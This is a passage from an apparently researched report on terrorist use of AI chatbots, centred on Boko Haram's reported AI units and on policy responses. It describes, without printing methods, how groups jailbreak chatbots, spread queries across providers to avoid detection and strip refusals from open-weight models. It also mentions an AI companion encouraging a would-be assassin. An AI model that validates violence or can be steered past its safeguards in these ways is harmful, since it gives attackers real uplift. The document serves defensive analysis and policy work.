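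A group that uses several chatbots needs only one to answer, so at a given average refusal rate, a wider spread between models also helps the group. Suppose three models refuse a certain request 90, 57 and 24 per cent of the time, an average of 57 per cent. The chance that at least one answers is about 88 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if each model refused 57 per cent of the time. Juelich made the same point when she told the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one".

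But 81 per cent is probably too high, because real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a question once is likely to refuse it again, and companies train their models in similar ways, so a request that one model blocks will often be blocked by others. In the extreme case, every model would always refuse the same 57 per cent of requests and always answer the other 43 per cent. A group's chance of getting an answer would then stay at 43 per cent however many times it asked. The true figure for three attempts should lie between 43 and 81 per cent, but the published averages are not enough to determine where.

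An answer may also be useless. Only about a third of the benchmark's responses beat a web search, so three independent attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one useful response, and a group would still have to recognise which one it was. Former members of Boko Haram described inaccurate answers and deaths during experiments with explosives, so extra answers could sometimes do more harm than good.

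Each attempt also gives the company another chance to notice. If a company detected one harmful attempt in 20, it would have a 14 per cent chance of detecting at least one of three attempts and a 40 per cent chance of detecting at least one of ten. A safeguard that forces an attacker to spend more time and make more attempts can therefore matter even if the attacker eventually gets an answer.

How much it helps to detect a dangerous user depends on what happens next. Boko Haram's foreign contacts reportedly arranged its accounts, so the group might have quickly replaced any it lost. An investigation that identified those contacts would hurt the group much more. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, though it is unclear how many involved terrorism. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September that users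 in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Companies can therefore identify some dangerous users in conflict zones, but nobody outside the companies knows how many they miss.

A company has no reason to look further into a single dual-use question, but it might have one if the same account asked a series of questions about repairs, defensive trenches and captured weapons. If the group spread those questions across six chatbots, no single company would see the whole series.

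### Models beyond the companies' reach

Bans and monitoring work only if the company runs the model. When someone uses ChatGPT, the question goes to computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can filter it, record it, link it to an account and close that account. It can also replace the model for every user with one that refuses more requests.

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer never receives the questions. The developer can release a safer version, but the user can keep the old one. If the user rents an open-weight model from an online service instead, that service could monitor the questions, though the developer still could not.

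The trained refusals do come with the file, because training changes the weights. But users can remove them, as the altered copies in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark showed. Hadley thinks this is probably possible for every open-weight model. He admits that nobody outside the companies knows how well the newest and largest models would resist such changes, and that removing the refusals can make a model perform worse. He knows of no major developer that has published a test of whether users could remove a new model's safeguards.

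Hadley largely agrees with the sceptics that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. But he thinks a capable model with its safeguards removed, running on private hardware, fits that description almost perfectly and is also very hard to detect.

The argument is strong for small models that run on a laptop, but weaker for the most capable ones. By Hadley's own account, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is too large for an individual to run on hardware at home. A solar-powered room in north-east Nigeria would be no better equipped. The group would have to accept a smaller model or find someone elsewhere to run a large one for it. Hadley worries about the second option, that a service in a permissive country will offer a powerful model without safeguards to anyone with an account. Using such a service would still require an internet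 connection, and the authorities might find its operator.

Governments also have less influence over open-weight models. Officials told AI companies that a voluntary US programme to test advanced models before release would not include open-weight ones, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, which cites Reuters.

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, by an amount that depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, Hadley reports. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. The gap is smaller on more general tests. Sebastian Raschka calculated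 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

The best open-weight models of December 2026 are far more capable than the chatbots Boko Haram's members used in 2024. If the group found someone to run one, it could get better help than former members described, without any developer being able to see its questions. The former members' accounts give no sign that it had done so by mid-2025.

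## How far has the practice spread?

Juelich presents Boko Haram as the first of many terrorist groups to use AI this way. So far there is little published evidence that other armed groups use chatbots for military operations. There is more evidence of use by individuals and small cells, but most of those cases look quite different from what former Boko Haram members described in Nigeria.

The quality of this evidence varies a lot. Researchers or investigators observed some uses directly, for example in messages or on a suspect's phone. Others were reported only by someone who was there, and analysts have inferred the rest.

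### The Islamic State's other affiliates

Juelich's study infers that the Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates as well as ISWAP. Even the evidence for ISWAP's training is testimony that nobody has independently confirmed, but the inference is reasonable. The Decoder reports that the Islamic State has offered training in prompting and jailbreaking since 2023. Some of ISWAP's lessons took place online, and an organisation that has prepared an online course can teach it to a second affiliate with little extra work.

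The history of drones suggests that skills can spread slowly between affiliates. ISWAP has used drones in operations since 2018. The Islamic State's Sahel branch reportedly used them when it attacked the airport at Niamey, in neighbouring Niger, in early 2026, and ACLED described this as the branch's first use of drones in that country. ACLED also calls ISWAP the most prolific user of drones among the Islamic State's African affiliates. Chatbots should spread faster, since a group needs only an account and an internet connection, but ISWAP's lead in drones may extend to other technologies.

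Some later publications treat the inference as a finding. One is *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research organisation in The Hague. It cites the Cambridge study as showing that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. Juelich interviewed former members of one insurgency, so the plural "affiliates" goes further than her evidence, and ICCT's sentence adds no independent evidence.

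United Nations officials warned the Security Council in February 2026 that the Islamic State and its affiliates were increasingly using advanced AI, according to the Dominican Republic Post. That use could include propaganda, and a group can start using AI without anyone teaching its members how.

Direct evidence that the practice has spread could come from a former member of another affiliate who described similar visits, ideally before hearing about Juelich's findings. Soldiers might also capture a laptop with the lessons on it. AI companies could check whether the same people paid for accounts that fighters used in two countries, although privacy software might hide the connection.

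### Organised groups outside the Islamic State

The best-documented case outside Nigeria comes from India. On 10 November 2025 a car bomb killed 11 people near the Red Fort in Delhi. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency filed a 7,500-page charge sheet against ten people, according to IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case*. The agency says all ten had links to Ansar Ghazwat-ul-Hind, which it considers an offshoot of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch.

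Investigators allege that one of the accused, whom they call the cell's "in-house engineer", used YouTube and ChatGPT to research explosive weapons. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* reports that he allegedly built some and tested them with other members. These allegations are not court findings, but they presumably rest on more than one person's memory.

The allegation is also narrower than some of the coverage suggests. It concerns the engineer, not the alleged mastermind, who died in the explosion. The weapons the engineer allegedly built were a different type from the car bomb. A picture caption in McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) nevertheless describes the attack itself as AI-assisted. The research may have helped with the car bomb too, but the reported charges don't establish that.

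Even on the narrower reading, the case partly supports Juelich. A cell linked to al-Qaeda had a technical specialist who allegedly consulted a chatbot, much as Boko Haram's factions reportedly put engineers into their AI units. No foreign AI trainer appears in the reported charges. If the allegations are true, a small organised group can start using chatbots for weapons research on one member's initiative.

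The evidence is weaker for Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali and neighbouring countries. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM has used AI to help modify its drones. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, writes that commercial drones modified with consumer tools and offline AI are now good enough for increasingly lethal operations. Rida Lyammouri says in Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* that offline AI tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming. Lyammouri is a fellow at the same think tank, so this similar claim isn't independent confirmation.

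JNIM's use of drones is well documented. ACLED has recorded more than 100 cases of drone violence by the group since 2023, about ten times the number of drone attacks it attributes to ISWAP since 2024. But AI's role in that use is inferred. A recovered drone with AI software on it, or testimony from someone who had installed the software, would be much stronger evidence.

"AI" here could mean software that helps a drone fly or a chatbot that answers questions about drones. If JNIM used flight software, the case shows armed groups adopting AI but provides little evidence about ChatGPT or its safeguards. The case is much closer to Boko Haram's if JNIM's technicians asked a chatbot for advice.

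Al-Shabaab is the main counterexample, though Tricia Bacon's view that it lags behind Boko Haram in using AI is also an inference.

### Channels that share advice

Supporters can pass on knowledge of AI without sending trainers anywhere. In June 2026, two Moonshot researchers described what they had seen in extremist channels. DW's summary the following month made the jihadists in those channels sound better organised than the researchers had. DW wrote that supporters of the Islamic State and right-wing groups regularly discussed AI, and then that "extremist actors" shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, so a reader could easily conclude that jihadists were sharing the subscriptions.

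The original analysis, Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, attributes this to sovereign citizens, who believe they can exempt themselves from a government's laws. They shared prompts and links to conversations on X and Telegram, worked together to get the answers they wanted, and promoted a chatbot that offers legal advice. Moonshot's researchers observed this directly, so it is good evidence of organised sharing among extremists, but it is not evidence about jihadists.

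Moonshot also found Telegram channels where jihadists teach one another about AI. The lessons were largely about protection, covering encryption, online data security and ways to avoid AI-enabled surveillance. On another platform, Islamic State supporters discussed models that criminals offer without safeguards and asked for advice on using them. Those who asked were probably not yet very skilled with these models.

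In a more worrying case, researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a technical forum where Islamic State supporters taught one another to use AI and get past its safeguards, the Dominican Republic Post reports. Al Jazeera obtained material in which supporters shared instructions for getting information about weapons. These findings help fill a gap left by Broekaert and Clarke, who had searched only open channels. The researchers observed supporters sharing advice, but the Post's report does not connect the forum to an attack.

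Extremists who can't learn the skills themselves could also buy AI tools. Neves reports that cybercriminals are well ahead of extremists in using AI, and that some people belong to both groups. Moonshot found sellers advertising AI tools for harassment and extortion to nihilistic violent extremists, a label for people drawn to violence with little or no political goal. Neves expects the skills to spread further as the two groups mix.

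That seems likely for online crime, where an AI tool can do much of the work. Neves describes a small group of fairly unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. AI tools can do much less of the work in an attack on an army base.

### How many individual cases there are

Lone attackers and small cells usually leave better records than insurgent groups do. ICCT had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In a review dated 28 October 2026, it analysed twelve plots in which chatbots supported the plotters. It examined whether AI played a part in preparing violence and excluded propaganda.

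Tech Against Terrorism gives larger figures. In July 2026 its incident tracker contained more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", involving at least 11 AI tools. The organisation links these cases to more than 70 deaths.

The larger count covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so it can include attackers with no political aim. It also isn't limited to Europe and North America. Some cases probably appear in both counts, so adding the counts together would probably overstate the total.

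A link between AI and 70 deaths does not mean that AI caused them. If a gunman asked a chatbot one useless question and then killed ten people, such a count could include all ten deaths. A few large attacks may also account for much of the total. The Delhi bombing alone would contribute 11 deaths, or about 15 per cent if the total were just above 70.

Neither count gives the number of plots in which nobody used AI, so they don't show how common its use is among attackers. Such counts would probably rise even if chatbots gave attackers no help. If 40 per cent of would-be attackers used chatbots for ordinary purposes, investigators who searched the devices in 100 plots would find AI conversations in about 40 of them. To show that AI made a difference, investigators would need to establish what the attacker learned from it and whether that affected the attack.

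Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects "a lot more attacks that involve the use of AI", but he doesn't think we can say that AI will lead to many more attacks.

*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 reports by security services in 23 European Union countries and found the overall terrorist threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they provide little evidence about later plots.

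### What AI contributed in individual cases

Planning help most closely matches what former Boko Haram members described. In June 2025, police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. According to GNET, he claimed he had "used AI" to help make it. Like some of Juelich's interviewees, he may have had reasons to give AI part of the credit or blame.

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager they suspected of planning an attack on a school. ICCT quotes their allegation that the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". The authorities have released few details, and planning could mean anything from getting technical advice to looking up a timetable, so it isn't yet clear how much AI helped.

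The school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, is harder to classify. GNET reports that the attacker used AI to prepare for the attack and to draft his manifesto. The preparation would count as planning help, although a knife attack requires much less technical advice than building a bomb.

A chatbot's emotional encouragement can affect what someone wants to do, even if the chatbot doesn't tell them how to do it. The clearest example is still Chail, the man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. A court heard that he had formed a relationship with an AI companion, which responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation puts radicalisation by chatbots under a separate heading from propaganda.

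Emily Klein, who wrote the June analysis with Neves, told DW that AI can move a person towards violence faster by validating grievances or encouraging existing beliefs. She sees no clear evidence that it is creating more terrorists. Such evidence would be hard to get, because people who ask a chatbot to approve of violence may already have made up their minds.

Single-question safety tests would probably miss this kind of harm, because a chatbot could refuse every request about weapons and still agree with a user's worst ideas for weeks. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study of chatbots and AI companions, calls for safety tests of longer conversations that escalate.

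Other uses are incidental to the violence. DW reports that the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and asked it who would be legally responsible for a fire started by a cigarette. These conversations may interest a prosecutor, but neither would have helped him start a fire.

According to DW, the Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a school shooting in February 2026. As DW describes it, the complaint does not claim that ChatGPT assisted the attacker. The case is relevant to how companies monitor their users, but it isn't evidence of uplift.

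### An organised group and a lone attacker

VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares four categories of people who misuse AI. The difference between an insurgent group and a lone attacker is especially large. The table compares what former members said about Boko Haram with the usual situation of a lone attacker.

| | Boko Haram | A lone attacker |
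|---|---|---|
| Learning to use chatbots | Foreign trainers, who gave more help on request | Online advice, or trial and error |
| Accounts | Several services, with accounts that others helped set up | Usually a personal account |
| Practice | Repeated attempts, even after members died | Little time, and one accident can end the plot |
| Checking answers | Engineers and bomb-makers, then commanders | Usually nobody |

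If an untrained teenager can get a dangerous answer from a chatbot, a trained unit with several accounts probably can too, but the unit's success doesn't show that an untrained individual could do the same. The former members who told Juelich that refusals were manageable were describing people who had learned how to respond to them.

Account bans also affect lone attackers and groups differently. A lone attacker may have given the company a name or phone number that police could use, while Boko Haram's contacts could have replaced a lost account. Bans that stop individuals may therefore not stop a group.

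A lone attacker has fewer people to ask than Boko Haram's members, who already had coaches in their camps, so he may gain more from each chatbot answer. Dass told DW that lone attackers used to get support from "virtual planners", members of armed groups who coached them over the internet from conflict zones. He thinks attackers now turn to chatbots instead, to some extent. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism similarly compares a bomb-making manual with a "bomb-making coach".

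The group was better placed than a beginner to use a good answer. A beginner might learn more from the same conversation and still fail to use it. Evidence about what a chatbot will tell one of them therefore applies fairly well to the other, but evidence about the resulting harm does not.

Emotional encouragement from chatbots applies least to Boko Haram. A chatbot may give an isolated person approval that nobody else does, but a Boko Haram fighter has comrades, preachers and a commander who can order him to attack. Most fighters also reportedly never used the chatbots themselves.

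The number of individual cases also doesn't show how many armed groups use AI, because police can examine a suspect's phone in New York or Montreal, but investigators rarely get a laptop from a camp in Mali or Somalia.

Small organised cells may be the best place to look next for evidence. The accused in Delhi had a specialist and companions who allegedly helped test his work, as an armed group might, but they operated where police could arrest them. Prosecutions of such cells could provide the chat logs missing from north-east Nigeria and other evidence of whether the plotters acted on the AI's answers.

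## What governments and AI companies are asked to do

Under most of the proposals, companies and governments would treat terrorist users as organised groups. Companies would test chatbots against trained teams and share warnings with security agencies, and the agencies would look for the people who train fighters and pay for their accounts. By early December 2026 most of these measures were still only proposals, and the US bill that deals most directly with terrorists' use of generative AI had passed only one chamber of Congress.

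On the Lawfare podcast, Byman asked for realistic recommendations. Juelich proposed minimum safety standards for all providers, tests against organised adversaries, a centre for sharing information, and more research into which groups are learning to use AI and from whom.

### Testing with trained teams

AI companies already use red teams, people who pose as attackers to find weaknesses. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that companies should also test their safeguards against "organized, trained networked adversaries". She wants the testers to behave as former Boko Haram members say the group did and, as she put it in HSToday, "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back".

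In such a test, several people would work together for weeks, sharing what worked and switching to another account if the company closed one. The company would measure how long the team took to get a useful answer, how many accounts it lost, and whether staff noticed that the accounts were linked. The last measurement is the most valuable, because tests that ask each question once can't provide it.

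A company can run this test on its own chatbot, but it can't easily find out what happens when the team moves to a competitor. That would take a government institute or another outside body with permission from several companies.

The testers should also work in more than one language. Bacon mentioned early research in which chatbots refused far fewer requests in Somali. According to Juelich, Boko Haram's members apparently typed mostly in English and Arabic, but she found that models also score fairly well in Hausa.

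In October 2026, in the second part of their VOX-Pol series, Allysa Czerwinsky and Stuart Macdonald asked developers to design tests for each kind of extremist and publish information about those tests. They object to tests built around a generic category of "violent extremist content" because jihadists, the extreme right and violent misogynists use different language and symbols and want different things from AI. Separate tests would help most with propaganda and less with Boko Haram's practical questions, since a request for advice on a captured vehicle needn't contain any sign of ideology.

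The main objection to testing is that a successful test produces a set of working methods, which would be dangerous if it leaked. In the Washington Examiner, Rebecca Hersman proposes carrying out sensitive evaluations in a classified setting. The testers could still publish how long they took and how many accounts they needed. Outsiders would have to trust those figures, but they already have to trust GAO, which has not disclosed which chatbot produced which attack plan.

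### Minimum standards and ordinary users

Better tests at the most careful companies would achieve little if a group could use another chatbot. Juelich therefore wants minimum standards across providers, so that a refusal is "not simply an invitation to try another one". CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test.

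Juelich doubts that companies would agree on such standards by themselves, so she thinks governments may have to step in. A US standard would cover five of the six companies whose chatbots former members named, but it might do little about the sixth, DeepSeek.

Standards that required chatbots to refuse more questions would also affect people with ordinary reasons to ask. Quarry engineers, chemistry students and people who clear landmines all need to know about explosives. Aid workers and soldiers in Borno may drive the same vehicles as the insurgents and need the same repair advice. If chatbots stopped giving that advice, the insurgents could still ask a mechanic.

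A narrow standard would avoid most of this problem. It could require AI models to refuse help with building explosive devices and planning attacks, but allow questions about repairs and transport. Companies could give verified professionals fuller answers, although someone clearing mines for a small local charity might find it hard to prove who they are. But a narrow standard would still allow much of what Boko Haram reportedly asked about. Those everyday questions look harmless, so companies would have to recognise the user to restrict them.

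### Sharing warnings

Hersman has proposed an AI threat fusion centre to recognise the user, and Juelich supports the idea. A fusion centre is an office where organisations combine information they normally keep apart. In Hersman's version, government officials with security clearance would work with designated representatives of AI companies. They would write assessments of how particular groups use AI or might try to, and run the classified tests.

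Suppose an intelligence agency learned an email address used by one of ISWAP's foreign trainers. The companies' representatives could check whether anyone had used it to open an account. If one company found an account, its records might show what the trainer was teaching and who else was paying for it, and the other companies could look for the same people. Juelich says misuse scattered across platforms would then appear "as one pattern rather than isolated fragments".

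An article in TIME also calls on companies and governments to cooperate. It argues that someone who uses AI today to explore a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a biological one. If so, a centre that looked only for biological weapons would miss early warnings.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald want a more open arrangement that includes social media platforms, outside researchers and people who work to prevent violence. They point to two existing channels. GIFCT, an industry body that works against terrorist use of the internet, set up a group for sharing warning signs in early 2026. The Frontier Model Forum brings together the leading AI developers, though it doesn't specialise in terrorism. Researchers would have a regular route for sending validated findings, including those from small websites unlikely to join a formal scheme. Such a route might have let Juelich warn the companies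 before July 2026, which was about three years after the reported training began.

The two arrangements conflict over security clearance, which protects intelligence sources and company secrets but would exclude many of the researchers and most foreign partners. One solution would be to let researchers send information to the centre without seeing what it holds. They would then rarely learn whether they had been right, which would make it harder to improve their work.

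Fusion centres also have a mixed record. The United States set up dozens of them after the September 11 attacks, and in 2012 a Senate subcommittee found that they had produced little useful intelligence on terrorism and sometimes endangered civil liberties. Those centres covered whole states and many kinds of crime, so a small one devoted to AI might do better. It would still need staff with the right expertise, and Bacon said the average terrorism analyst can't keep up with both AI and a particular group's leaders and operations. She wants intelligence agencies to appoint people responsible specifically for AI, but such experts can earn six- or seven-figure salaries elsewhere.

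### Privacy and reports to the police

Monitoring chatbot conversations to find terrorists means that software examines messages from a great many other people. Users tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, often because they don't want to tell anyone else.

Even an accurate monitoring system would mostly flag harmless people. Consider a hypothetical chatbot with 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning violence. If its monitoring software flagged 90 per cent of those 500 and only one in 10,000 of the others, it would flag 450 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flagged user in 100 would be planning violence. If the company reported everyone flagged to the police, officers would spend nearly all their time on these reports investigating harmless users, such as novelists, students and people who had made a bad joke.

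Human reviewers could catch many of these mistakes before anyone called the police, but they would have to read private conversations. A company could intrude less by starting with specific information, such as an address supplied by an agency under a court order. This would work better against Boko Haram's foreign contacts than against a teenager no agency has information about.

Companies also face pressure to report more users. British Columbia, for example, plans to sue OpenAI over a user it did not report. A company that expects blame for every attacker it misses, but not for mistaken reports, will tend to report too many people. If companies published how many reports they made and how many turned out to be justified, outsiders could see whether they were reporting too many.

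Participants in workshop discussions described by GNET blamed this kind of conflict for slow government action. Officials find it hard to justify surveillance before any harm has occurred, so they usually regulate afterwards.

It also matters which government receives the information. Bacon warned that when a state acquires AI surveillance for counterterrorism, the technology "doesn't stay counterterrorism purposes". Somalia's government showed her a system, almost ready for use, that monitors social media in Somali. It could track al-Shabaab's propaganda but also the government's critics, and no technology company would be able to intervene. She added that such abuses could worsen the grievances that armed groups exploit. An AI company that reported users to every government that asked would create a similar danger.

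### Trainers, payments and subscriptions

Juelich wants security agencies to trace "which groups are being trained by whom and how that expertise spreads". A fairly small number of foreign contacts reportedly taught the commanders and arranged the accounts, so arresting one trainer or identifying one payer could affect many fighters.

AI companies hold the billing records, banks and payment firms can identify the payer, and police or intelligence agencies can act on the name. US authorities could begin without a new law, because knowingly giving material support to a designated terrorist organisation such as Boko Haram is already a crime.

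The payments are hard to detect because they are tiny. Four subscriptions at $20 a month, a common price in 2024, would cost $960 a year. A bank that looks for unusually large transfers won't notice them, and a sympathiser abroad can pay with an ordinary card. Many chatbots also have free versions. GNET reports that Boko Haram increasingly uses mobile money and cryptocurrencies, and that gaps in Nigeria's rules against terrorist financing let such transfers continue.

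Small payments can reveal connections even if stopping them saves little money. One person who pays for several accounts that others use from the Lake Chad area would be worth investigating whatever the amount, although privacy software might hide where the users are. Because the trainers could replace a blocked card within days, an agency might learn more by watching the account for a while than by blocking the card. The AI company would then have to keep serving a suspected terrorist, perhaps while blocking harmful answers, and few companies would want to do that without clear legal instructions.

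Discussing weapons of mass destruction on the podcast, Juelich also said that cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone individual, while a well-funded group is more likely to be discouraged by higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. The same reasoning supports going after Boko Haram's trainers. But trainers who teach online avoid the risk of arrest on the way to the camps, so the measure could move more of the training online.

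### Models already downloaded

None of these measures can recall an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. Juelich concedes that even the best safeguards offer "very little practical security" if highly capable open-weight models are freely available. The Cinder co-founder writing in War on the Rocks expects the advantages of such models to be "catnip for violent non-state actors".

Before releasing a model, companies can test whether users could easily remove its safeguards, and withhold the weights if the model would be too dangerous without them. Sites that host models can take down copies altered to answer harmful requests, and firms that rent out computers can check who their customers are. These steps would make powerful models harder to get or run, but people who already have the files can keep copying them.

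A ban on releasing capable open-weight models would go further, but it would have serious drawbacks. Universities, small companies and governments that don't want to depend on a foreign supplier all use these models. A ban in one country would also leave models from other countries available. And it would not have prevented the uses that former members described, since they apparently relied on ordinary online accounts.

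Governments can also make a chatbot's answers less useful by keeping the group from getting the weapons and materials it would need to act on them. An answer about a captured weapon is useless to a group that hasn't captured one. Better-defended bases and armouries, and controls on explosive materials, would therefore help regardless of which model the group used.

### What Congress has done

GAO's test gave Congress recent evidence, but GAO can only investigate and advise. It can't order a company to change its chatbot.

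The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act is the bill closest to Juelich's request for more evidence. According to PolicySoup's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Director of National Intelligence and assess terrorist threats involving generative AI every year for five years. Each assessment would analyse incidents from the previous year.

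The bill has had little visible opposition. A House committee approved it by 21 votes to none, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). It went to the Senate's homeland security committee the next day. On 11 June, Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced the Senate version, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), which went to the same committee. LegiScan listed no further action as of September. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass the legislation by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends.

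A yearly report would be a modest step, since it wouldn't require companies to test anything or share information. It would also concern threats to the United States, while Boko Haram mostly kills people in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. An assessment based on the previous year's incidents could easily have missed the group's AI units in 2024, because nobody outside the group had reported them. The report's main value would be to make an agency responsible for looking for such uses of AI. Responsibility is less clear now. When the Washington Examiner asked about the Cambridge study, the US cybersecurity agency described its work on national cyber defences, which has little to do with bombs or captured weapons.

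Several broader proposals from 2026 concern "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose such risks. It would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed another framework for catastrophic risks.

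Whether such laws would apply to what Boko Haram reportedly did depends on how they define the word. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines it narrowly. There must be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving one of a few specified dangers, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot's advice to someone building a conventional bomb would fall outside that definition, however many people the bomb killed. A federal law with similar wording would repeat the imbalance that Breaking Defense criticised in the companies' own safety work.

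A House draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers might apply more widely, because an injured person could bring a case after an ordinary attack. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the draft's sponsor released it on the same day as the Senate framework. Victims in Borno would still struggle to use it, because they would need to show that a chatbot had contributed to a particular attack, and the company or the insurgents would hold the evidence.

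Binding rules made little progress in the autumn. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. Because it is voluntary, the accord does least to restrain providers that don't care much about safety, which are Juelich's main worry.

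### Nigeria, China and the United Nations

Nigeria can do some things that Congress and chatbot companies can't. It could close the gaps in its rules on terrorist financing, and its soldiers are the people most likely to recover a laptop from a camp. Since 2016 it has also run Operation Safe Corridor, a rehabilitation programme for former fighters. Staff could ask participants about AI training, but people in government custody may say what they think officials want to hear, so the programme would be most useful if it helped investigators find devices and records.

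If Nigeria used AI against the insurgents, it would face the problem Bacon described in Somalia. Cameras and software that track fighters in a city can also track journalists and opposition politicians. Courts or legislators would have to set limits on the system before the army came to depend on it.

Cooperation between the United States and China would help with minimum standards, because companies in those two countries made all six of the named chatbots. Chow reported in July on growing calls for the two governments to discuss misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups in their planned AI safety talks. Each government would hesitate to tell the other about weaknesses in its companies' models, since that information could also be used for espionage. They could begin with less sensitive information, such as accounts linked to known terrorists. They wouldn't have to argue about whether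 Boko Haram counts as a terrorist group, because both sit on the UN Security Council, whose sanctions committee listed it in 2014.

On 29 June, shortly before the Cambridge study came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that new technologies were "super-charging" terrorism and said better cooperation between countries could "close critical gaps", according to IANS's *AI, digital platforms super-charging terrorist capabilities* (2026).

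In September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI held a non-binding side event for UN officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts. Its summary, *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), links to the New York Times report on Boko Haram as evidence that terrorists increasingly use language models for weapons and attack planning. The event's stated themes were radicalisation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although the summary also mentions explosives.
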